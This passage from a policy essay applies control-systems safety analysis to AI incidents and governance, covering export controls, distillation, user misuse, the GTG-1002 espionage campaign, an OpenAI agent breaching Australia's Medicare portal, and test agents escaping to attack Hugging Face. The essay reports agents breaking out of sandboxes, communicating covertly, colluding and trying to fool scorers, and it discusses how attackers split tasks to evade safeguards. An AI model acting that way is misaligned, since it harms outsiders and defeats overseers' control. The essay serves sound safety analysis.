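The government's reason is less certain. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the technique had uncovered only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Commerce lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

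Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this command the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It was fast but affected far more people than it was aimed at. A customer's software may send requests to the model on behalf of dozens of employees, and Anthropic would have needed to know each one's nationality. Feedback was also poor, because a developer that doesn't know exactly what worries the government can't tell when it has fixed the problem.

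If a German hospital had built its record keeping on Fable 5, the suspension, which was decided in Washington, would have shut that software down without any German authority having a say. A German analyst should therefore consider the US Commerce Department as well as Anthropic when listing foreign actors that could cause a loss.

### What the environment model hides

By leaving every foreign developer outside the boundary, an analyst can miss hazards that begin at home.

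International rivalry may weaken domestic safeguards. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent later argued that a technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Whether or not they are right, a Chinese developer can change what American officials are willing to require without doing anything in the United States. If Chinese officials reason the same way, each government has a reason to hurry when the other does.

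An analyst using the environment model could record this pressure as a disturbance but would miss the American contribution to it. If the diagram includes both systems, the analyst can also ask whether officials have an accurate process model of their rival. A regulator that wrongly believes a foreign competitor is weeks away from a breakthrough might waive a test unnecessarily.

Foreign developers can also extract capabilities through ordinary accounts by putting many questions to a stronger model and training their own on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need, so someone checking accounts one at a time could easily miss the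 pattern. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, but they suggest that comparing accounts with one another would be a useful control action. Developers would also have to share their findings, because a company blocked by one developer can open accounts with another. An analyst who treats "a foreign developer catches up" as simply a fact about the environment is unlikely to think of either measure.

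The same is true of theft. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, a thief could copy it in:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

No government agency is likely to respond fast enough to stop a theft of model weights, so the developer needs a passive control, such as a strict limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. If the national model treats foreign developers as part of the environment, a foreign company running the stolen copy looks like any other strong competitor, and the domestic security failure may not appear.

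Open-weight models from abroad also limit how long a domestic restriction is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. If the United States kept a new hacking capability off the market for a year, and foreign open models followed with that lag, anyone could download an equivalent for the last five to eight months of that year. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 was much shorter than the lag.

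A few months can still be valuable if hospitals use them to repair their software, so an analyst should write down who will do what before the restriction loses its effect. The estimates describe a general lag, and open models may catch up faster or slower on any particular task. The lag may also depend on American decisions, since if some open models improve by distilling closed ones, stopping the distillation could make them fall further behind.

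### Australia's view of OpenAI

For Australia, OpenAI is a foreign developer. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, on June 18 American time (early June 19 in Australia). The agent ran commands on the server without a password and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

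Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. Counting in Australian dates:

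54 days to record + 29 days to report + 5 days to disconnect = 88 days

OpenAI may have known slightly before August 12, which would make the first figure smaller and the second larger without changing the total.

Services Australia had full authority over its own portal and used that authority within days, but it lacked feedback. Its security center operates around the clock, yet Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The government therefore depended on a foreign company to tell it what had happened on its own server, and the company decided when to do so. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts better first. He apologized and said the company had learned to give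 warning even with partial information.

The missing feedback link would look like this:

OpenAI's monitoring → a staffed Australian contact point → the agency whose system the agent entered

Both arrows need work. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI has since begun to monitor training in real time, which Kwon said had enabled it to alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. That is far better than 83 days, but the account is the company's own and the practice is voluntary. Within the Australian government, news of the Medicare breach did not reach the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute or the national cybersecurity coordinator until September 19, nine days after the email. A contact point would have to both receive warnings and pass them on to whoever needs them.

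A faster warning would have let Services Australia fix the vulnerability before somebody else used it, but it would not have stopped the agent, which entered and left the portal before any official could have reacted. Keeping the agent out of other people's computers requires control over OpenAI's training environment, and Australia has no direct control over that.

The Australian government is trying to get some indirectly. On November 10, it announced six binding duties for developers, including rapid incident reporting and scrutiny by independent experts, and a new regulator that could impose heavy penalties. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reports that the government gave no starting date and expected to introduce the bill in early 2027. The duties should make reports more reliable if OpenAI wants to keep doing business in Australia. It seems to, since Kwon flew from the United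 States to apologize in person at the hearing. But its head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they have announced few details. The White House announced the channel, along with a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement set no date for opening the channel. The announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify an alert or what each government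 would tell the other.

On November 10, Bessent said that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Neither commitment establishes who is responsible for responding to an alert.

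In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Medicare case shows why domestic reporting matters. If OpenAI takes 83 days to report a breach, a channel between Washington and Beijing can't deliver the warning any sooner unless an American agency discovers the breach some other way.

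The choice of threshold is just as important. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission, which would include a breach like the one in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would fall below that threshold because Services Australia rated its impact as low.

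If an alert requires serious harm, the first one could arrive when the hospital's network is already down. A low threshold brings many more alerts, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organizations around the world of incidents involving its agents. It still seems better for incidents that cross a border, because investigators can often establish that an agent broke in before they know how much damage it did. The governments could sort the alerts by urgency.

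An alert can reveal something useful to a rival, such as an unrepaired weakness in a government network. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. An official who fears a leak may withhold a warning, so the analyst should list a withheld alert as an unsafe control action on both sides.

### Whether to draw links that barely work

A serious objection to putting foreign firms inside a national model is that it implies control that doesn't exist. A legislator who sees an arrow from Australia's planned regulator to OpenAI may conclude that someone is handling the problem, but the bill isn't law, and OpenAI could leave the Australian market. A Chinese developer with no American customers has even less reason to comply with an American agency. On this view, it is more honest to leave such companies outside the model and plan for the worst.

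However, an analyst who leaves a link out can't discover how weak it is. If an Australian analyst had drawn an arrow from OpenAI to Services Australia before June, the method would have required them to describe what feedback it carried and how fast. They would have found that OpenAI could email a public inbox that staff checked once a day. A named contact and a telephone number would have been an easy improvement that required no authority over OpenAI.

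This is a good reason to draw weak links, provided that the analyst grades each one for authority, feedback and speed and doesn't rely on it where failure would be disastrous. The analyst can check for such reliance by deleting the link and seeing whether the safety constraint still holds. If American hospitals would be safe only when Beijing called in time, they need offline backups whatever the two governments agree. If a regulator's authority over OpenAI comes mainly from the company's wish to keep Australian customers, the analyst should write that condition next to the arrow, because the regulator would have little authority once OpenAI left Australia.

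## Misuse by end users as a disturbance or as controlled behavior

A developer can close the account of someone who misuses its model, but it can't decide what that person does next. This applies both to a lone criminal and to someone working for a foreign company that is copying the model's abilities through fraudulent accounts. An analyst can therefore treat users as part of the environment or place them inside the system as people whose behavior depends partly on what the developer does.

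### Two ways to put users into one equation

Control engineers describe how a system changes with an equation of this form:

x′ = f(x, u, d)

Here x is the system's present state, u is the controller's action, d is a disturbance, and f is the rule that combines them to give the next state, x′. For a developer worried about hacking, x might include the number of abusive accounts and the computers people have already broken into with the model's help. The developer's actions, u, include refusing requests and closing accounts.

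If users are part of the environment, everything they do belongs in d. The developer has to choose u so that the next state is safe for every plausible d, which gives a strict safety constraint:

If the system boundary excludes users, the safety constraint is that the model must not give anyone help that could bring down a hospital network, however they ask and however many accounts they open.

If users are inside, their behavior becomes a response to the developer's actions:

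x′ = f(x, u, b(u), d)

The new term, b(u), is what users do given the controls they face. The disturbance now covers only what remains, such as a new hacking technique that someone publishes elsewhere. The constraint changes too:

If users are modeled as inside the system boundary, the developer must stop an abusive user before they have received enough help to cause a loss, and must keep them from coming back.

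This second constraint tolerates some harmful requests. It also makes the developer's speed matter.

### A hundred abusive accounts

Suppose 100 abusive accounts each make 40 harmful requests an hour. Banning them after 24 hours or after 2 hours gives these totals:

100 × 40 × 24 = 96,000 requests

100 × 40 × 2 = 8,000 requests

The faster ban prevents 88,000 requests, but only if the banned users stay away. If each one can open a new account within an hour, each spends two hours out of every three making requests, and the daily total is 64,000. More generally, where T is the number of hours before a ban and R is the number of hours before the user returns:

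requests per day = 96,000 × T ÷ (T + R)

If users can return immediately, R is zero and the total is 96,000 no matter how quickly the developer bans them. If the developer bans users after two hours and they return an hour later, it could cut the total to 32,000 either by banning them within 30 minutes or by making their return take four hours.

Each of the developer's options changes a different number in the example, and determined users have a way around each of them:

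| Control | What it changes | How a determined user may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Shortens the time before a ban | Splits the work into requests that look harmless |
| Identity checks | Lengthen the time before a return | Uses somebody else's account |
| A limit on requests | Lowers the 40 requests an hour | Opens more accounts |
| Prosecution | Lowers the number of people who try | Works from a country that won't cooperate |

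An analyst who puts users inside the boundary has to include how they respond to new controls. Otherwise the model will leave out any decline in a control's effectiveness as users adapt to it.

Counting requests can also mislead, because some harms need only one answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of ways to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If real attempts succeeded as often as those tests and independently of one another, the chance of at least one success in 26 attempts would be:

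1 − 0.915²⁶ ≈ 0.90

At 40 requests an hour, that takes 39 minutes. The estimate is crude, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse similar ones, and OpenAI has safeguards besides refusals. But if one answer is enough to cause the loss, a ban after two hours comes too late, and the developer needs the stricter constraint. Bans are more useful against attacks that take thousands of requests.

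### How STPA for security treats attackers

William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Leveson extended STPA to security in a method called STPA-Sec. It starts with the losses to prevent and the vulnerable states that could lead to them. Security analysts often start instead by listing possible attackers, with their motives and skills, and then add defenses against each. Young and Leveson argue that defenders know little about attackers and have little control over them, but can study and change their own systems. The steps of STPA-Sec are the same as in ordinary STPA until the last, when the analyst also considers deliberate interference as a possible cause of an unsafe command.

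In the hospital example, the system is in a vulnerable state when one administrator password lets the maintenance agent delete both the live records and every backup. An extortionist could steal the password, a spy could trick the agent, or the agent could delete the backups by itself. An offline copy protects the hospital in all three cases, and the contractor doesn't need to know who the attacker is.

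This favors leaving attackers outside the boundary when the defender can remove the vulnerable state, or when bans and threats of prosecution don't influence the attacker. Stolen accounts are a good example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, rotating the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Another attacker switched automatically to each victim's keys after stealing them. An attacker with a stock of stolen keys can return almost immediately after a ban. An identity check would find a genuine business, and a ban would cut off that business along with the attacker.

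The customer who owns the key should still be inside the boundary. Anthropic found that many customers had accidentally exposed keys in public code or in their own apps, so the analyst can treat leaving a key in public code as an unsafe control action.

STPA-Sec is harder to apply when the same capability is both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help the hospital's engineers repair them or help a thief exploit them. The developer can't remove this vulnerable state without withholding the capability from both, so it has to consider who is asking. Young and Leveson allow for this, because they postpone the study of attackers but don't abandon it.

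### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The account is Anthropic's own, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude.

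The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate. In STPA terms, they gave the controller false feedback, so its process model was wrong. Checking requests one at a time was unlikely to correct it. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the useful feedback came from the pattern across requests.

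Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. But the ten-day response alone was much longer than a single intrusion could take. In Anthropic's examples, the AI needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and another two to six to copy and sort a database. The bans could limit how many more organizations the group attacked, but they were too slow to protect one already under attack.

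A ban also doesn't undo damage already done. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude. In the equation, closing an account changes what users can do next but leaves the compromised computers in x. Only the victims can remove the intruders, so warning them is a separate control action with its own deadline.

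The case partly supports putting users inside the system boundary. Monitoring was slow, but it found misuse that refusals had missed. However, a state-backed group can afford new accounts and has little to fear from foreign prosecutors, so the developer can't rely on deterrence.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) suggests that a developer would miss many dangerous users if it watched only the experts. Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the potential impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that year to 56 percent in the second, although better detection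 may explain some of the increase. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so it can't show how many abusers escaped detection.

### Verified users and everyone else

OpenAI treats misuse both as a disturbance and as controlled behavior when it limits access to Astra's hacking abilities. In September 2026, it announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests from the public and initially gave only a small group of testers full access to these capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI then planned to expand access through Daybreak, its program for people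 who defend computer systems.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the outer filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that are trained specifically for security work and refuse less. OpenAI controls access to both through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations. Since September 1, individual members have also needed hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

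The levels differ more than their entry requirements suggest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Red, completed 95.0 percent of advanced security requests in an internal OpenAI test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its public safeguards and 2.0 percent through Blue. These figures predate Astra's release, but they show that verification alone gave Blue users little more help with the riskiest work. OpenAI introduced a successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on November 5. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a CyberScoop report that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior.

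OpenAI plans for worst-case behavior from unverified users and relies heavily on refusals for them. Verified users are inside the system boundary, where they get more help in exchange for accepting more control. Users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk form an intermediate group. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from these users, so the model's behavior depends partly on the user's record.

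Putting verified users inside the system boundary lets an analyst examine the decision to grant access. OpenAI might approve a front company, or leave access open after an engineer loses her job at a hospital. It might also approve a legitimate defender too late. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access and technical help. A utility that first applies during an attack loses time to verification, so applying in advance would be safer.

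Refusing a legitimate defender can be unsafe too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across frontier models. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. They have a point, because OpenAI's refusals don't restrain people who use another company's weights. But as long as the best open models remain some months behind, lifting the limits for everyone would give those attackers a better tool than they have now. A defender who can show that a refusal is delaying repairs has a good case for faster verification.

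### Whether calling misuse a disturbance excuses anyone

Treating a criminal's misuse as a disturbance, the way an engineer treats bad weather, may seem to excuse the criminal, since nobody blames a storm for an accident. It may also seem to excuse the developer, who can say that the misuse came from outside its system.

The objection is mistaken because the boundary determines what the developer should plan for, not who is at fault. When a building's designer assumes that someone will try to break in, the burglar is still guilty, but the designer has a reason to fit stronger locks. Likewise, a developer that treats users as environment can't defend a weak safeguard by pointing out that the user broke its terms of service, because its analysis assumed that somebody would. Whether the developer should pay for the harm is a separate legal question. *A Framework for the Private Governance of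 Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from some liability for customers' misuse, but a developer with that protection would still need the safeguards.

The objection is stronger as a warning about how people use the analysis afterward. A model that places users outside the system boundary contains no constraints on them, so investigators who use it as a checklist will find only the developer's mistakes. They need to examine separately what the user knew and intended. A company may also take the label "environment" to mean that misuse is not its responsibility, so the analyst should write the assumption about users next to the safeguard it requires.

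### Whether controlling users invites surveillance

The opposite objection is that once users are treated as a process to control, the developer will always want more feedback about them. In the account example, a shorter time to a ban always reduces the number of harmful requests, and the formula sets no limit on how short that time should be. The developer could justify reading every conversation, keeping records for years and sharing them with the police. People who use a model to discuss an illness or criticize their government would have good reason to be afraid.

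Even accurate monitoring affects many innocent people when abuse is rare. Suppose a developer has one million accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector catches 95 percent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

95 abusive accounts + 9,999 innocent accounts = 10,094 flagged accounts

Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged accounts are abusive. If the developer bans every flagged account, it cuts off about 105 innocent customers for each abuser it catches.

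OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may make errors of this kind, slowing or stopping legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It has also given its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users so they can catch abuse spread over several conversations. That is a sensible response to campaigns like GTG-1002, but it means examining more of what those users write, and some of them will be innocent.

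STPA can limit surveillance if the list of losses includes harm to users, just as it should include harm to a compute provider's customers. Monitoring can then be an unsafe control action, for instance if the developer continues it long after a suspicion has proved false. The analyst can also ask for the mildest effective response. The developer might first apply stricter refusals to a flagged account, then have a person review it, and remove access only if the review confirms the abuse.

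Changing the system boundary doesn't remove the conflict between privacy and control. A developer can read less of what users write if it makes it harder for banned users to return quickly, but doing so usually means collecting identity documents, which could endanger a dissident who needs to remain anonymous. If the developer leaves all users outside the boundary and monitors none of them, it may have to refuse useful help to everyone.

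The surveillance objection is therefore strongest against treating the whole public as controlled, and weaker against closely monitoring people who apply for dangerous capabilities, know the conditions and can decline. Even these people need limits on what the developer does with their data. For example, The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that Daybreak customers can opt out of having OpenAI train models on their usage.

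### Users whom the product misleads

Some people cause harm because the product gave them a false picture of what it was doing. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in which the rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce this movement. Without this feedback, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to correct the software rather than punish the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

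Suppose a hospital engineer asks the maintenance agent to delete old files once it has made a new backup. The screen shows "backup complete" when the backup has only begun, so the engineer approves the deletion, and the hospital loses records. An extortionist might have sent the agent the same command. Banning the engineer would not prevent another loss, because the next engineer would see the same message.

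The engineer is best modeled as a controller who needs accurate feedback. The analyst can then ask what the screen should show before anyone approves a deletion. Similar questions apply to Astra. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. That review protects the user only if the message explains what the agent is about to do and what could go wrong.

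Intent is also a poor guide to how much damage a person can do. Guru and colleagues consider an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working cyberweapon. They add the parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them, because multiplying would give a user with no harmful intent a score of zero. The developer still has to contain the weapon, but may only need to warn the user and explain what the agent has made.

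To tell misled users from malicious ones, an analyst can ask whether accurate information would have changed what the person did. The hospital engineer would have waited if told that the backup was unfinished, but the extortionist would have gone ahead because an unfinished backup helps with extortion. A developer can test this by correcting a misleading message and seeing whether the harmful requests stop. If they do, the product was at fault, and the developer should restore access for anyone it banned for acting on the message.

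## Starting the model at public release or before it

A developer trains a model, tests it and often uses it for its own work before any customer has access. An analyst therefore has to choose when the control structure begins as well as whom it includes. Laws and company policies often focus on the decision to release a model. If the analyst begins there too, the first control action in the diagram is "approve release", and nobody in it can prevent harm that happens earlier.

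### The phases of a model's life

Each phase has its own hazards:

| Phase | What happens | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer adjusts the model's weights, partly by rewarding it for completing tasks. | The model earns rewards by cheating and learns to look for ways around restrictions. |
| Testing | Evaluators measure what the model can do, sometimes with safeguards switched off. | The model attacks computers that aren't part of the test. |
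| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work, such as writing code. | The model puts an error into the software that trains its successor. |
| Limited access | Selected customers use the model. | A customer with special access fails to protect its account. |
| General release | Anyone can buy access or download the weights. | The hospital contractor gives the model more permissions than its safeguards can handle. |
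| Retirement | The developer withdraws the model and stores or deletes the weights. | Hospital software that depends on the model stops working. |

A model can be in several phases at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol to the public while testing copies of it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's approval of the commercial version was no evidence that the test copies were safe. The analyst should therefore assign a phase to each use of a model and list the safeguards and access that apply to it.

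An analyst who starts at release treats training and testing as part of the environment, which delivers a finished model for approval. In the third step of STPA, the analyst then asks whether the developer might approve a dangerous model or approve one before the tests are complete, but not whether somebody should have stopped a test, because stopping a test isn't among the control actions. The analyst can still assume the worst about the finished model and require thorough checks, but checks at release can't undo damage the model did during a test.

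OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes oversight that begins before public release. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It adopted much of this system after an accident in the research stage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents.

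According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble had begun months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving messages for one another on an internal service. The company had accidentally given them tasks they could not complete. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the same service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

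A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. The next day, agents were online again and had set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

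Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

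OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had a task that no one could complete as intended. No OpenAI model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On either account, the design of the test contributed to the attack, so the people who choose the tasks belong in the control structure.

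METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. To read the transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

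OpenAI's timeline allows a rough test of whether the company could have responded in time. Agents reached the internet early on July 8 and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on July 19:

feedback delay of 276 hours > time to harm of 76 hours

On July 17, after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. It did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had played a role. With that delay, OpenAI could not have prevented the breach, however quickly it then decided and acted.

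### What a release-based model would contain and miss

A control structure that starts at release would include the people who approve a model, the filters that screen customers' requests, and the staff who close abusive accounts. In July, these controls were either switched off or irrelevant. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers of Codex, its coding tool, could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the original level. An analyst who looked only at those safeguards might have rated them highly, perhaps correctly for customers' use, but Hugging Face would still have been in danger.

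The release-based model would leave out several control actions that mattered:

- Staff left a test running after the June 27 alert.
- OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, before the responsible leaders understood how the agents were communicating.
- The training process rewarded some agents for going outside their intended limits. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, such behavior became more common as training went on.
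- The people who assembled the training and test tasks included some that agents could not complete, which gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to score.

Starting the model at public release would also leave out a feedback failure. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders of the response didn't grasp its importance in July. An analyst who started with training could ask who should receive an observation like this and what that person must do with it. When an outside firm runs the tests, its staff and network belong in these loops too.

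Carlucci and colleagues had modeled a company's internal use of an AI agent and found that nobody in the public documents had the job of pausing it. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes deciding who can pause or end such activity.

Hugging Face had no say in the test, although it could detect the intrusion and cut off access. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the incident to a new aircraft crashing into people on the ground during a test flight. The comparison suggests that an analysis of testing should count losses to outsiders, even if the system boundary includes only the developer.

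### The September incident and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on July 25. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it planned to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards.

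On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got past a network restriction and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has since built a control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

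Eighteen minutes from escape to human review is a great improvement on July, although the figures are OpenAI's own. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive a serious alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity:

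0.5 hours to alert + 0.5 hours to decide < 30 hours to harm

That leaves plenty of time, even with some delay in carrying out the pause. But a replay is an easy test, because the people who designed the new monitoring already knew about the attack. The June 27 alert also shows that early feedback achieves little if the person who receives it lets the test continue.

OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A control structure that starts at public release can represent this as a refusal to approve release, but it cannot represent the pauses in training and testing, which were the actions that could stop agents already running.

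### AI at work behind closed doors

Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that oversight should start before public release. It expects AI companies to use their most capable systems internally before anyone else can. Companies have a strong incentive to use these systems for AI research, where a system with goals its developers didn't intend could influence the design of its successors. Faster research would also give a company more powerful systems, which it might use to gain economic or political power without outsiders noticing. Apollo found almost no governance of this internal use, so it proposed that companies extend their safety policies to cover it, restrict who may use a model and for what, and share information with governments.

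The Hugging Face incident supports the general claim that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but it is weaker evidence for the dangers that worried Apollo most. The agents were taking a test, and neither investigation found that they were trying to influence future models or that anyone at OpenAI was using them to gain power. An analyst who includes internal deployment should therefore list sabotage of research as a separate hazard, with its own controls. For example, the developer could have people check a sample of an agent's experiments, including some that appear to have failed for ordinary reasons.

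Some evidence suggests that AI now does much of this internal work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't distinguish between research that used released models and research that used unreleased ones. In both cases the use is internal, so a control structure that covers only customers would miss it.

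Release-based controls can fail to cover a developer's own use of a released model. An employee might run it without the public version's filters and with access to the code for the next model. Transformer points out that a malicious insider could also misuse a model that lacks safeguards. The analyst can examine both problems by adding the control action "grant an employee access" and asking who approves the access and when it ends.

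### Where the law begins

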